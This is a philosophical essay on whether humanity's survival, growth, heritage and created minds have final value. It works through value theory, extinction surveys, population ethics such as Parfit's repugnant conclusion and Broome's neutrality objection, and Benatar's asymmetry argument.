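# Should humanity count the survival and growth of its descendants and creations among its ultimate values?

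## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

People commonly hope that humanity will last, but philosophers disagree about what, if anything, justifies that hope. Some hold that the future matters only because of the welfare of those who live in it. Others hold that the continuation of humanity is valuable in itself, and some of them would say the same of human culture, or of minds that people might build. If they are right, the survival and growth of humanity's descendants and creations belong among the ultimate values, those that a person or society does not justify by pointing to something further. The dispute is part of axiology, the theory of what is good and what is better than what.

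Suppose everyone now alive lives out a full and happy life, and nobody has any more children because each person freely decides against it. Machines look after the last of the old, and nobody suffers or is wronged. Does the world lose anything?

Anyone who answers yes has to say what the loss consists of, since a person who answers no can point out that the loss, if there is one, happens to nobody. The loss might be the good lives that further people would have led, humanity itself, or the music that nobody will play again. One of these could be lost without the others, so testing the claim requires separate terms for them.

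### Final, instrumental and intrinsic value

Something has instrumental value when it is good because of what it brings about, and final value when it is good for its own sake. Langton's *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (2007) gives the example of penicillin, which had instrumental value for millennia before anyone discovered its powers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference with a chain of reasons. Helping people in need is good because it is good that they get what they need, and that may be good because it pleases them. Eventually the only answer left to "why is that good?" is "it just is", and whatever that answer applies to has final value.

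We can question the value of posterity in the same way, by asking why it would be good for there to be people in the year 2300. Someone who answers that they will enjoy their lives gives final value to the enjoyment, and someone who answers that they can finish what we began gives it to the unfinished work. Only someone who answers that it is simply good for humanity to go on gives final value to humanity's continuation.

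People can care about a thing for its own sake even if it has no final value. In Langton's examples, a miser loves money for its own sake, though money is merely useful, and a child loves a tattered teddy bear that has no value at all. So even if nearly everyone cares about posterity for its own sake, their caring is at best evidence about its final value.

Intrinsic value, in the strict sense, is value that depends only on a thing's own properties and not on its history or its relations to other things. Many philosophers use "intrinsic" and "final" interchangeably, as G. E. Moore did in *Principia Ethica* (1903). In *Two Distinctions in Goodness*, Korsgaard (1983) argued that this usage conflates two distinctions, one between ends and means and the other between the value a thing has in itself and the value it gets from another source. In one of her examples, people who want a mink coat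 would not swap it for a plastic parka that kept the cold out better, so they do not want it merely as a means. Yet the coat's value depends on human physiology, economics and what fur symbolises.

Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, uses the example of the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, considers this the most powerful case. The pen has long since served its purpose, but Kagan suggests that the world is richer for its existence and would be poorer for its destruction. A perfect replica would lack whatever is special about it. If Kagan is right, the pen has final value because of its history. Being a descendant or an inheritance is also a relation to the past. If all final value had to be intrinsic, later people could matter for their own sake because they were happy or wise, but not because they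 continued something that came before them.

Tucker thinks the example fails. On Kagan's account, the pen has final value because it was so useful, and it was useful because emancipation was good. "Because" is transitive, so the pen's value derives from the value of emancipation, and derived value is not final. Tucker thinks the pen instead has sentimental value, which is value for people with certain feelings about Lincoln, whereas final value is impartial. The argument is strong against relics but weaker where the relevant history does not involve the value of something else. Tucker concedes that it may not apply to a forest "untouched by human hands". It is not obvious whether descent from humanity is more like the pen or the forest, but if someone values later people because present people are valuable, the value they see in later people seems to be derived, like the pen's.

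### Four claims, each at three strengths

The question of humanity's ultimate values contains at least four claims, and a person can accept any one of them without accepting the others.

- Later generations matter for their own sake. Nearly everyone agrees that future people will count once they exist. The disputed claim is that it is good in itself that they come to exist.
- Their growth matters for its own sake, whether growth means more people, wider settlement or higher attainments.
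- Heritage matters for its own sake: the works, practices, knowledge and projects that one generation receives and can pass on.
- Created minds matter for their own sake. These are minds that people make, such as conscious artificial intelligences or software copies of human brains, if such things are possible. (Whether they would have moral status, the standing of a being whose interests count for its own sake, is a large question in itself.)

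Someone might want a steady population of one billion to last as long as the sun allows, but see no value in adding another billion. A curator might want the paintings to survive and be content for aliens to look after them. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure is good in itself, would welcome created minds that enjoy their existence but wouldn't mind the loss of the paintings.

The claim about later generations is also ambiguous about what we ultimately value. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), a post on a philosophy blog, distinguishes things of ultimate concern, on whose behalf we have reasons to act, from things that contribute value to something larger. Someone may want there to be future people out of concern for those people, or because they keep a civilisation going. In the second case, she ultimately cares about the civilisation, and the people are parts of it.

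Each claim also comes in different strengths. Suppose a government can spend a large sum either on hospitals or on telescopes that would slightly lower the chance of an asteroid ending humanity. If survival is one value among several, officials have to weigh the two and might choose the hospitals. If survival outranks everything else, they must choose the telescopes, however slight the improvement. If survival is instead a limit on how people may pursue their other values, the government may build hospitals and never buy a telescope, but it may not risk humanity's existence to build more hospitals.

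Some philosophers hold that certain goods outrank others, or are "higher," in the sense that any amount of a higher good is better than any amount of a lower one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, W. D. Ross seems to have thought this of virtue and pleasure. If survival is higher in this sense, a one-in-a-billion cut in the risk of extinction would be worth closing every hospital on Earth. A defender can say instead that survival is merely very weighty, but then enough of something else can outweigh it, and the position becomes the modest one with a large weight given to survival. The modest position also faces a difficulty, because weighing values presupposes that they are comparable. On some views, certain values share no scale, so a conflict between them may have no correct resolution.

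### One strong answer

Allen Tough (1991) states the strong form of the claim more directly than most writers in *What Is Most Important of All?*, a chapter of his book *Crucial Questions About the Future*. He sets six exercises. In the last, the reader imagines giving up her life, anonymously, in return for a guarantee of any one thing she chooses. Tough's answer to all six is "the continued existence and flourishing of human civilization". He writes that no other goal, value or priority is more important.

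Tough's detailed position is milder than his headline claim. If forced to choose, he would save humanity before dolphins or elephants, but he rates human civilisation only "somewhat more important" than any other single species, and he could readily accept the flourishing of all life on Earth as an alternative answer. So he does not seem to think that any amount of his supreme value outweighs any amount of anything else. He also hopes for a world in which population growth has virtually ceased, and would consider a smaller human population for the sake of other species. He therefore accepts the claims about later generations and heritage but rejects growth, at least in numbers. He adds to the supreme value what he calls an overriding principle, that no generation should leave its successors fewer opportunities and resources than it had itself. This principle limits how people may meet today's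 needs.

Some of Tough's reasons support a different conclusion from the one he draws. He observes that if civilisation collapses, careers, paintings, victories and children are lost with it, so anyone who puts other priorities first may lose those too. This is true, and it makes survival enormously important, but only as a precondition for other goods. Oxygen is also a precondition of every human good, and nobody counts it among the ultimate values. To show that survival has final value, Tough would have to show that something is still missing when every other good is accounted for. The opening case is meant to pose that problem.

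### Whose reasons, and reasons to do what

Tough gives two answers, depending on the standpoint. To a being contemplating the entire universe, good, wise and compassionate advanced life has supreme value wherever it occurs, and other civilisations would presumably be as important as ours. "From our own standpoint", human civilisation has supreme importance. The first answer concerns impersonal value, which gives every agent the same reason to act. If human survival has impersonal value, a stranger from another galaxy has as much reason to protect it as any human does. The second answer involves partiality, the extra weight people give to something because of their own relation to it. A mother who saves her own child first need not think her child is better than the others, and she does not expect other parents to put her child first.

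Impersonal value and partiality can lead to opposite judgments. If impersonally valuable advanced life is what matters, the end of humanity might be no great loss in a galaxy full of wise civilisations. A person moved by partiality would find the loss just as bitter with those civilisations as without them. Tucker's objection about Lincoln's pen applies here too. In his view, a value that exists only for those who stand in the right relation to humanity is real and may be important, but it is not final value.

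People can respond to something valuable by promoting, preserving or honouring it. To promote it is to bring about as much of it as possible, to preserve it is to keep what already exists, and to honour it is to act with respect for it even when disrespect would produce more of it. Someone who honours honesty would not tell a lie even to make three other people truthful. A museum that sold its one Vermeer to commission ten fine new pictures might promote beauty while failing to preserve it.

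This choice of response is connected to the earlier argument about pens and coats. A follower of Ross would say that final value belongs to the fact that the pen played its part in history, not to the pen itself. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2000), in *A distinction in value*, reply that such facts, if they are valuable at all, get their value from the things involved. They suspect that people trace all value to states of affairs because they wrongly assume that the only fitting responses to value are to prefer it and promote it. We can prefer a state of affairs or bring it about, but we can also cherish or protect a thing. If humanity is a valuable thing in this sense, as later philosophers have argued at length, we may have reason to protect it without having reason to increase it. The claim about growth requires promoting value, while preserving it is enough for the claims about later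 generations and heritage.

None of this yet establishes what anyone must do. Korsgaard separates the goodness of things worth choosing from the rightness of actions and the moral worth of characters. On one form of consequentialism, whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are compared with those of the alternatives, so the value of a future directly creates duties. On other views, duties require something more than good consequences, so it might be better if a couple had a happy child even though they do no wrong by having none. Tough quotes the political philosopher Brian Barry, who similarly thought that justice forbids leaving successors worse off, but that making them better off is "a nice thing to do but not required by justice".

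A duty also need not be owed to anyone. Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, cites H. J. McCloskey's remark that a duty to preserve a great painting, even one held by the last person in the universe, is a duty concerning the painting, not a duty *to* it. In the opening case, no future person exists to whom the living could owe anything, but the living might still have a duty concerning humanity.

The word "good" is similarly ambiguous. Health is good for a villain because it serves his interests, but one can still deny that it is good that he is healthy. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone, so the opening case involves no loss. Those who think that adding good lives makes the world better can recognize a loss there. Population ethics is largely the study of this disagreement.

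### Two tests and their limits

Moore tested whether something is good in itself by imagining it existing alone, "in absolute isolation", and judging whether its existence would be good. To compare two things, he imagined each alone. He thought this refuted hedonism, since a hedonist must prefer a world of pure pleasure to one with very slightly less pleasure but also love, knowledge and beauty. He also used it against Henry Sidgwick, who had said that nobody would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature that no one could possibly contemplate. Moore imagined two worlds that no human being could ever see, one as beautiful as can be and the other a single heap of filth. He thought it would be better for the beautiful world to exist.

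Moore later gave this up. According to Lamb, by 1912 Moore held that nothing can be intrinsically good unless it contains some feeling and some other form of consciousness, and in 1942 he wrote that no state of affairs can be good unless somebody in it is having an experience. This change affects the four claims differently. On Moore's later view, a library on an empty Earth is worth nothing in itself, while a community of conscious successors, born or made, could be worth a great deal.

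The test has a more serious limit than Moore's change of mind. Imagining a thing in isolation removes its relations to other things, so the test cannot detect value that depends on those relations. A generation imagined alone has no ancestors, and Lincoln's pen imagined alone has no connection to Lincoln. The test also conflicts with Moore's own principle of organic unities, which holds that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts. For example, he thought that the consciousness of a beautiful object is very valuable, though the consciousness and the object are each worth little separately. If human history is such a whole, judging one century in isolation will miss whatever it adds to the rest. The test suits claims about the worth of conscious lives but is nearly useless for claims about inheritance.

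Richard Routley devised the other test in 1973, in a paper on environmental ethics. The last man to survive the collapse of the world system destroys every animal and plant he can reach, and we can suppose he does it painlessly. Routley used the case against a principle he considered central to Western ethics, that people may do as they wish provided they do not harm others or irreparably harm themselves. The last man complies with this principle, but Routley judged that he acts wrongly and concluded that the principle is false.

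Lamb points out that Routley's original paper does not mention intrinsic value and that its conclusion concerns what is permissible, though readers often take the case to show that nature has intrinsic value. The last man's act may be wrong simply because his motive is vicious. Routley's companion case, the last people, addresses that possibility. Radiation has made a large population sterile. They humanely kill off the wild animals and turn all the forests into quarries and plantations, perhaps for the best of reasons, such as meeting their own reasonable needs. Anyone who still thinks they behave badly cannot blame malice, and may have to say that what they destroyed was worth more than the use they got from it.

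In 1974, Stanley Benn applied the idea to heritage by imagining that the whole human species, and any other persons there may be, will perish next Christmas Day. He found it at least plausible that the simultaneous destruction of some outstanding works of art would be "a cause for additional regret" to anyone who cared about art, even though no one would be left to see them. Lamb doubts that many people share the feeling. Don Mannison objected more generally that a defender of the argument has nothing to offer people who lack the intuition, and that a survey of people's responses would not show which response is correct.

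Routley's last man case is the wrong test of the claim about later generations, because it fixes the end of humanity in advance and varies only what is destroyed along with it. Testing that claim requires last people who could have had children and chose not to, as in the opening case. Mannison's objection also applies to that case. The case alone cannot show that someone who considers this contented final generation and feels no loss is mistaken, so persuading them takes an argument.

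## Whether adding future lives adds value

The simplest reply to someone who sees no loss in the contented last generation is that good lives go unlived. In *The Futurity Problem* (1978), Gregory Kavka considered nearly the same case, in which everyone now living agrees to be sterilised so that they can consume and pollute without worrying about posterity. Kavka recognised that this can't be unfair to future generations, because if the plan works there will be none, but he thought a moral person should care anyway. Religious answers aside, people explain the value of human life by its pleasures, by experiences and relationships such as loving another person, or by what human beings can accomplish. The lives of future people would almost certainly have all these features, so they would be valuable too, whichever explanation is right. Kavka took this as a reason to create them.

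He also argued that the species would carry on its art and science, but someone could accept that reason without caring how many people there are to do it. His main argument is that survival matters because nobody can lead a good life in 2300 unless somebody is alive then. But one reason to save a drowning woman is that she would lose something by dying, whereas a woman who is never conceived loses nothing. So even if a life would be valuable to the person living it, it does not follow that the world is better for containing it.

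### Parfit's comparison

At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nobody disputes that each is worse than the one before. Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He thought the opposite because, in The Psychologist's summary, even a tiny remnant could continue civilisation for millions of years.

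If only deaths counted, Parfit's ranking would be wrong. With eight billion people alive, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion, and killing the rest would add only 80 million. But if the survivors' descendants brought the population back to eight billion and kept it there for another million years, with each person living for eighty years, there would be about 100 trillion future lives. That is more than ten thousand times the number lost in the 99% war. Parfit's ranking follows if those lives count for anything like as much as the lives of people who already exist.

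In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying the settlement of other stars. He supposed that the local supercluster of galaxies has about 10^13 stars and that ten billion people could live around each, which gives 10^23 people at a time. If each person lives a hundred years, every second of delay means tens of trillions fewer lives. He put the loss at about 10^38 lives per century of delay if minds can run on computers and civilisations use the energy of stars for computation. He argued that safety should take priority over speed because the stars will last for billions of years, so cutting the risk of extinction by a single percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

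These figures rest on assumptions about engineering, but Bostrom's conclusion does not depend on the largest of them. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) conservatively estimates humanity's potential at 10^16 lives of normal length. The conclusion does depend on the value assumptions that an unlived good life is a loss and that a trillion such losses are a trillion times as bad as one. People who reject the first assumption will not consider an empty galaxy a waste, and those who reject the second may think very little is wasted.

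### What survey participants think

Parfit was right about other people's reactions, at least when nobody prompts them. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order then said whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. In a British sample, only 50 of 213 chose the second difference and so found extinction uniquely bad.

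Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile without killing anyone. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In a fourth, humanity would recover if necessary and then live for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way".

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
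|---|---|---|---|
| People die, no prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

*Share of participants with the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad.*

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people neglect the long term because sympathy for the victims draws their attention to the immediate deaths. They also questioned 28 people who called reducing existential risk their most important cause, and 24 found extinction uniquely bad without any prompt.

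The results are weaker evidence for the value of future lives than they first appear. In the version with the very good future, participants also read that extinction would mean the permanent loss of "all of human knowledge and culture", which the unprompted version does not mention, so concern for heritage may explain some of the jump from 23% to 77%. In the sterility version, which is closest to the case of the contented last generation because nobody dies early, fewer than half of the participants in either country found extinction uniquely bad. In the US sample, the increase over the unprompted version was not statistically significant. Schubert and colleagues also asked a separate group of 183 Americans directly whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, close to neutral.

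The researchers ran the American and Oxford replications themselves. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans and Chinese whether extinction within about a century would be good, bad or neither, though they did not repeat Parfit's comparison. Between 66% and 70% of each sample called it bad, and 21% to 27% called it neither. The reasons American participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. A different American sample ranked eight problems for society and put preventing extinction below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Most people seem to accept something like the modest claim, that survival is one value among several, and many of them for reasons other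 than the number of happy people.

### Making people happy and making happy people

Anyone who feels no loss in the opening case can appeal to the person-affecting view, since people who never exist are not worse off than they would have been. Parfit rejected this conclusion, but in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* he granted that such principles are not obviously mistaken, because it is natural to ask how an outcome can be bad if it is bad for nobody.

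*The Further Future* uses an example about energy policy to show what is wrong with the strict person-affecting view. A community chooses between two policies, both completely safe for two centuries. The Risky Policy gives people a somewhat higher standard of living during that time, but then causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands. Most people think this is the worse choice. But the choice of policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, and who is born depends partly on when they are conceived. After two centuries, none of the victims would have existed under the safer policy. If their lives were still worth living, the Risky Policy was worse for none of them, and it was better for the people who chose it. A strict person-affecting view therefore implies that the Risky Policy is not worse at all.

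This is the non-identity problem, and it persuades many philosophers that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. It does not show that more people are better than fewer. Suppose the same number of people would live under either policy. Someone can think it is worse if the people alive in 2250, whoever they are, live badly, and still be indifferent to how many people there are. Parfit thought that cases with different numbers of people raise the hardest questions.

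Jan Narveson (1973) put this indifference to numbers in a slogan: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls it the intuition of neutrality and thinks it shapes practical judgment more than people notice. If a government makes the roads safer, some of the people it saves will have children, and the total welfare of those children and later descendants will generally exceed that of the people saved. Yet economists ignore the descendants' welfare when they estimate the value of road safety. Broome questions the explanation that the world has enough people already and each newcomer uses up resources. He points out that existing people use up resources too, and nobody concludes that we should save fewer of them.

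Almost everyone thinks it is bad to create a child who will know nothing but suffering. Yet on the common view, a possible child's happiness does not count in favour of creating her, even though her misery would count against it. This asymmetry is awkward for a person-affecting view. If existence cannot be better for the happy child, because she would otherwise not have existed, it is hard to see how it can be worse for the miserable one. A defender can reply that the miserable child, once born, has a complaint, whereas a happy child who is never born does not exist to have one. That may explain why the miserable child's parents did wrong, but it does not obviously explain why a world with the happy child in it is no better than one without her.

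Kavka's discussion of a poor couple shows that much of the ordinary view can be kept without neutrality. If another child would mean serious deprivation for the children they have, Kavka thinks the couple should have no more. But if they know they will have more children anyway, they should give those children's needs equal weight. He also thinks that a generation facing scarcity could reasonably have fewer children. These judgments don't require that extra people are worthless or that future people matter less. They are equally compatible with the view that an extra good life has some value but sometimes requires too great a sacrifice.

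### Broome's objection in numbers

Broome finds neutrality attractive but argues that it must be rejected as a claim about goodness. Suppose that one person already exists, that a second might come into existence, and that adding a person at any welfare level between 1 and 4 is neutral.

| World | Existing person | Added person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | never exists |
| B | 6 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 4 |

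If "neutral" means that the world with the extra person is exactly as good as the world without her, then A is as good as both B and C, so B and C are equally good. But C is better than B, because it has the same two people, with one just as well off and the other much better off. Neutrality can therefore mean equal goodness only at one precise level of welfare. Adding a person above that level improves the world, and adding one below it makes the world worse. People who sympathised with Narveson's slogan thought neutrality covered more than a single level.

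A defender can say instead that A and B are incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Broome takes the standard example from Sartre, whose student had to choose between staying in France with a mother who desperately needed him and leaving to fight with the Free French. Neither option seems better, but they do not seem to be tied, because slightly improving one would not make it better than the other. Unlike equality, incommensurateness is not transitive, so A can be incommensurate with both B and C while C is better than B, and the contradiction disappears.

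From B to D, one person drops from 6 to 5 and the other rises from 1 to 4. The total is higher, the distribution is more equal and the worse-off person does better, so almost everyone who compares outcomes at all will call D better than B. If A were better than D, it would therefore also be better than B. But B is not worse than A, because adding the second person was neutral, so D cannot be worse than A either. Yet the move from A to D combines a real loss to the existing person with a supposedly neutral addition, which ought to be bad on balance. Broome calls this sort of neutrality greedy, because the addition cancels out the loss.

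The effect grows with the number of people added. If we compare worlds with the same people by adding up their welfare, one newcomer at 4 can cancel any loss smaller than 3 to the existing person, and two newcomers can cancel any loss smaller than 6. Broome is mainly concerned with cases such as global warming, which he expects to kill tens of millions of people. It will also change the size of the population, since each person begins a line of descendants and ten million people in Bangladesh live within a metre of sea level. Most of us think we can ignore the change in population and condemn the killing. If neutrality is greedy, the change in population probably cancels the badness of the killing, whether the population grows or shrinks, and global warming is neither bad nor good, which Broome thinks is absurd.

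Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, defends neutrality by arguing that greediness is acceptable. On his account, two worlds are incommensurate when it is permissible to prefer either. Neutrality then means that people may reasonably differ over how much an added life weighs, not that it weighs nothing, so some may reasonably prefer D to A while others prefer A to D. Sartre's student would be in the same position if his mother's need became slightly less desperate. If greediness disproves incommensurateness in the case of added lives, it seems to disprove it in every other case too.

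I find this convincing as a defence of consistency.

It is less convincing as a defence of ignoring population when judging a road scheme or a climate policy, which is what people wanted neutrality to permit. If an added life can offset a death, or even put the comparison in doubt, those judgments have to take population into account.

Another defence restates the intuition as a claim about duty rather than value, namely that couples do no wrong by remaining childless. Broome allows that neutrality may be defensible in this form, and that we may likewise have no responsibility for the size of the world's population. But this does not show that nothing is lost in the opening case, because the last generation could be within its rights and still make the world worse by its choice. Some philosophers stay neutral about added lives but count the end of humanity itself as a loss, which is a different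 account of why survival matters.

Broome himself proposes a single neutral level of lifetime welfare. To make this less jarring, he suggests in *Cost-benefit analysis and population* (2000) that the level might be very vague, so that over a wide range of welfare levels an added life is neither determinately good nor determinately bad. He concedes that this too has incredible implications for cost-benefit analysis.

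Discounting would shrink the whole problem by counting welfare for less the later it comes. At a steady annual rate, the welfare of people living a few centuries from now could count for almost nothing. Broome replies that any rate high enough to do this also makes the killing of thousands in Caesar's Gallic Wars far worse than the killing of millions in the Second World War. Discounting only from the present onwards avoids this result, but then which of two events is worse depends on when one asks, and people could act for the best today while knowing that their successors will be right to undo what they did.

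### How many lives, and how good

If adding lives can improve the world, the claim about growth needs a way to weigh the number of lives against their quality. One population might have 10 billion people at welfare 80, who live very well, and another might have 1,000 billion people at welfare 1, whose lives are only just worth living. On the total view, the better population is the one with more total welfare, while on the average view it is the one with more welfare per person. On a critical-level view, each life adds its welfare minus a fixed level, here 10, so a life below that level subtracts value. Broome's single neutral level works the same way.

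| View | 10 billion at 80 | 1,000 billion at 1 | Better population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 800 billion | 1,000 billion | The larger |
| Average | 80 | 1 | The smaller |
| Critical level of 10 | 700 billion | −9,000 billion | The smaller |

The total view's verdict is an instance of what Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. Ryberg (2019), in *Repugnant Conclusion*, quotes it as the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives "barely worth living". Henry Sidgwick had noticed the implication in 1874. It follows because any positive value per life, however small, exceeds any given total when multiplied by enough people.

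Even without the total view, a series of small steps can lead to the repugnant conclusion. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets out the argument. For illustration, suppose there are 10 billion people at a wellbeing level of 80. Adding another 10 billion at 40, whose lives are worth living and who affect nobody else, does not seem to make things worse. Replacing this unequal population, whose average is 60, with 20 billion people all at 61 improves both the average and equality. So the 20 billion at 61 seem to be better than the original 10 billion at 80, and repeating the steps leads to an enormous population with lives barely worth living. The argument assumes that all populations are comparable. Someone who believes in a neutral range can reject it at the first round by saying that the 20 billion are neither worse nor better than the original population.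 This is another instance of the greedy result, and Broome notes that his example is a version of Parfit's paradox.

The rival views also have problems. On the average view, adding a child with welfare 79 to a population at 80 makes the world worse, even though she is delighted to be alive and harms nobody. Adding people who suffer at −70 to a world where everyone suffers at −80 makes it better. On the critical-level view, with the level at 10, adding a thousand people at welfare 9 counts as −1,000 and adding ten people in torment at −50 counts as −600, so adding the people in torment is less bad. Gustaf Arrhenius named this the Sadistic Conclusion. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) thought the name unfair, because those who accept the view would regret that such people exist, but he could not see how the view could be true. A critical level also only raises the welfare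 level at which the repugnant conclusion arises. A trillion people at welfare 11 are still better than 10 billion at 80, by 1,000 billion to 700 billion, and whether that is repugnant depends on how good a life at 11 is.

Other ways to avoid the conclusion include denying that "better than" is transitive and denying that any amount of slightly good life can add up to a very good one. The encyclopedia article *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) observes that such theories often succeed but have other counterintuitive results. Some philosophers accept the conclusion, arguing that nobody can picture a trillion lives and that people who try to imagine a life barely worth living tend to imagine one that is not worth living. Counting growth among the ultimate values because more good lives are better leads to this conclusion, unless something limits how much value additional lives can add.

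### Value that levels off

One such limit is to have additional people add less value as the population grows. The online textbook chapter *Population Ethics* describes variable value theories, which resemble the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones. A simple version multiplies average welfare by n/(n + 10), where n is the number of people in billions. The 10 billion people at welfare 80 then score 80 × 0.5, or 40. The 1,000 billion people at welfare 1 score just under 1, so the repugnant conclusion does not follow. At a steady welfare of 80, growing from 10 to 100 billion people raises the score from 40 to about 73, but growing from 100 to 1,000 billion raises it only to about 79, so later growth adds little value.

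If we apply a flattening curve to total welfare, a larger total is still better, though perhaps only slightly, so the repugnant conclusion remains, but the attitude to risk changes. In "Better Futures" (2025), a series from the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask how hard it would be to reach a future nearly as good as possible. *No Easy Eutopia*, a paper in the series, contrasts linear value, which rises in proportion to resources, with value that has an upper bound. On a linear view, scale matters most. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the value possible.

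Linear views also imply that extraordinary gambles are worth taking. Forethought imagines a choice between a guaranteed utopia limited to our solar system and a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise. On a linear view, even if the solar-system utopia were worth as much as an ideal Milky Way, the gamble's expected value would be well over a hundred thousand times as high. On a bounded view, the solar-system utopia might be worth 80% of the best feasible future, to use one of Forethought's illustrative figures, in which case nobody should take the gamble. People who value survival more than growth will probably find the bounded view closer to their own.

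Moorhouse and MacAskill are doubtful that the bounded view can be made to work. If the bound applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains a vast number of other civilisations, then humanity's contribution covers only a tiny, almost straight stretch of the curve, so the view is linear in practice. If the bound applies only to the difference humanity makes, much depends on how bad things are counted. If good and bad things each have their own bounded curve, a civilisation spread across every reachable star could lose more than half its achievable value through a single star system's worth of bad things. If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the curve, and leave the downside unbounded, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one, and the view may imply that extinction is better. These are serious problems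 for a formula, but less clearly so for someone who has no formula and thinks that a second galaxy of happy people matters less than the first.

Even on a linear view, the size of the future is only part of its value. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, the future will be 10% as good as the best feasible one. The expected value is then 8% of the best. Removing every threat to survival would raise it to 10%, while making the future as good as possible without reducing those threats would raise it to 80%. The second gain is 72 percentage points, 36 times the first. MacAskill does not conclude that people should stop working on survival, because improving the long-run future may be much harder, and he considers this the strongest argument against his approach. A related model in the series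 treats the value of the future as a product of factors between zero and one. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that we could easily produce futures of negative value. Securing survival could do harm if such a future is a realistic possibility, and David Benatar and others think it is more than that.

### Survival and growth as means

On all these views, survival is valuable only as a means to good lives. It is enormously valuable if good lives depend on it, worthless if they do not, and harmful if it leads to bad ones. The same is true of growth, but the views differ on how much it is worth. On the total view, adding good lives increases value without limit. On views where value levels off, each additional good life adds less than the one before. On the average view, new lives add value only if they raise the average.

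On the total view, it also doesn't matter who lives the good lives. Forethought defines extinction as the human population falling to zero without "a morally valuable successor", so humanity could disappear without counting as extinct if it left such a successor. If humanity's end allowed another species to exist that otherwise never would have, and that species had as many lives as we would have had, each as good as ours would have been, the total view implies that no value would be lost.

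Total and average welfare don't depend on when people live. Suppose humanity could have either 10 billion people in each of ten centuries, or 100 billion people spread over several planets for one century and then nobody. If all of them live equally well, both histories have the same total welfare, the same average, and the same sum above any critical level. Someone who still prefers the thousand-year history must value something besides the lives in it.

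## Arguments that human survival is bad or indifferent

The philosopher David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more people, and no more conscious life of any kind, however well most of it went. Others think the end of humanity would be no loss, or a loss only if the future were going to be good.

Not all of these conclusions contradict the claim that survival has final value. If an ancient oak is valuable for its own sake but its roots are about to bring down a school, it is better to fell the tree, even though it has value. Likewise, someone can value survival for its own sake and still think it bad on the whole because the suffering that comes with it outweighs that value. This view contradicts only the strong claim that survival outranks everything else.

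Calling human survival indifferent usually means denying that it has any final value. If it had even a little, a future with humanity would be better than an otherwise identical future without it. The view that survival is good only under certain conditions can mean two things. Survival may have final value that too much suffering can outweigh, or it may have only instrumental value because it matters only for the good lives it makes possible.

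Someone can be indifferent to whether humanity survives and still care how it ends. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process causes suffering or early death. Torres holds such a view. A catastrophe that killed eight billion people would, Torres thinks, be unimaginably terrible, but nothing bad would happen if everyone freely decided to have no children.

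### Benatar's asymmetry

In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), Benatar compares a person's existence with the alternative in which that person never exists.

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad |

Hardly anyone disputes the left-hand column. In the right-hand column, Benatar claims that the absence of pain is good even though nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is not bad unless somebody is deprived of it. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing when it comes to pain, and no disadvantage when it comes to pleasure. Since every life contains some pain, he concludes that coming into existence is always a net harm, so people should not have children and it would be better if humanity died out.

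Torres reports that Benatar accepts only a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, and rejects a "killing-extinction", in which people are killed. Benatar even allows that the last people's lives might be so miserable that some new births would be justified to make the decline more gradual.

The bottom-right cell is the disputed one. Benatar defends it partly by arguing that it seems to explain why people object to creating a miserable child but not to failing to create a happy one.

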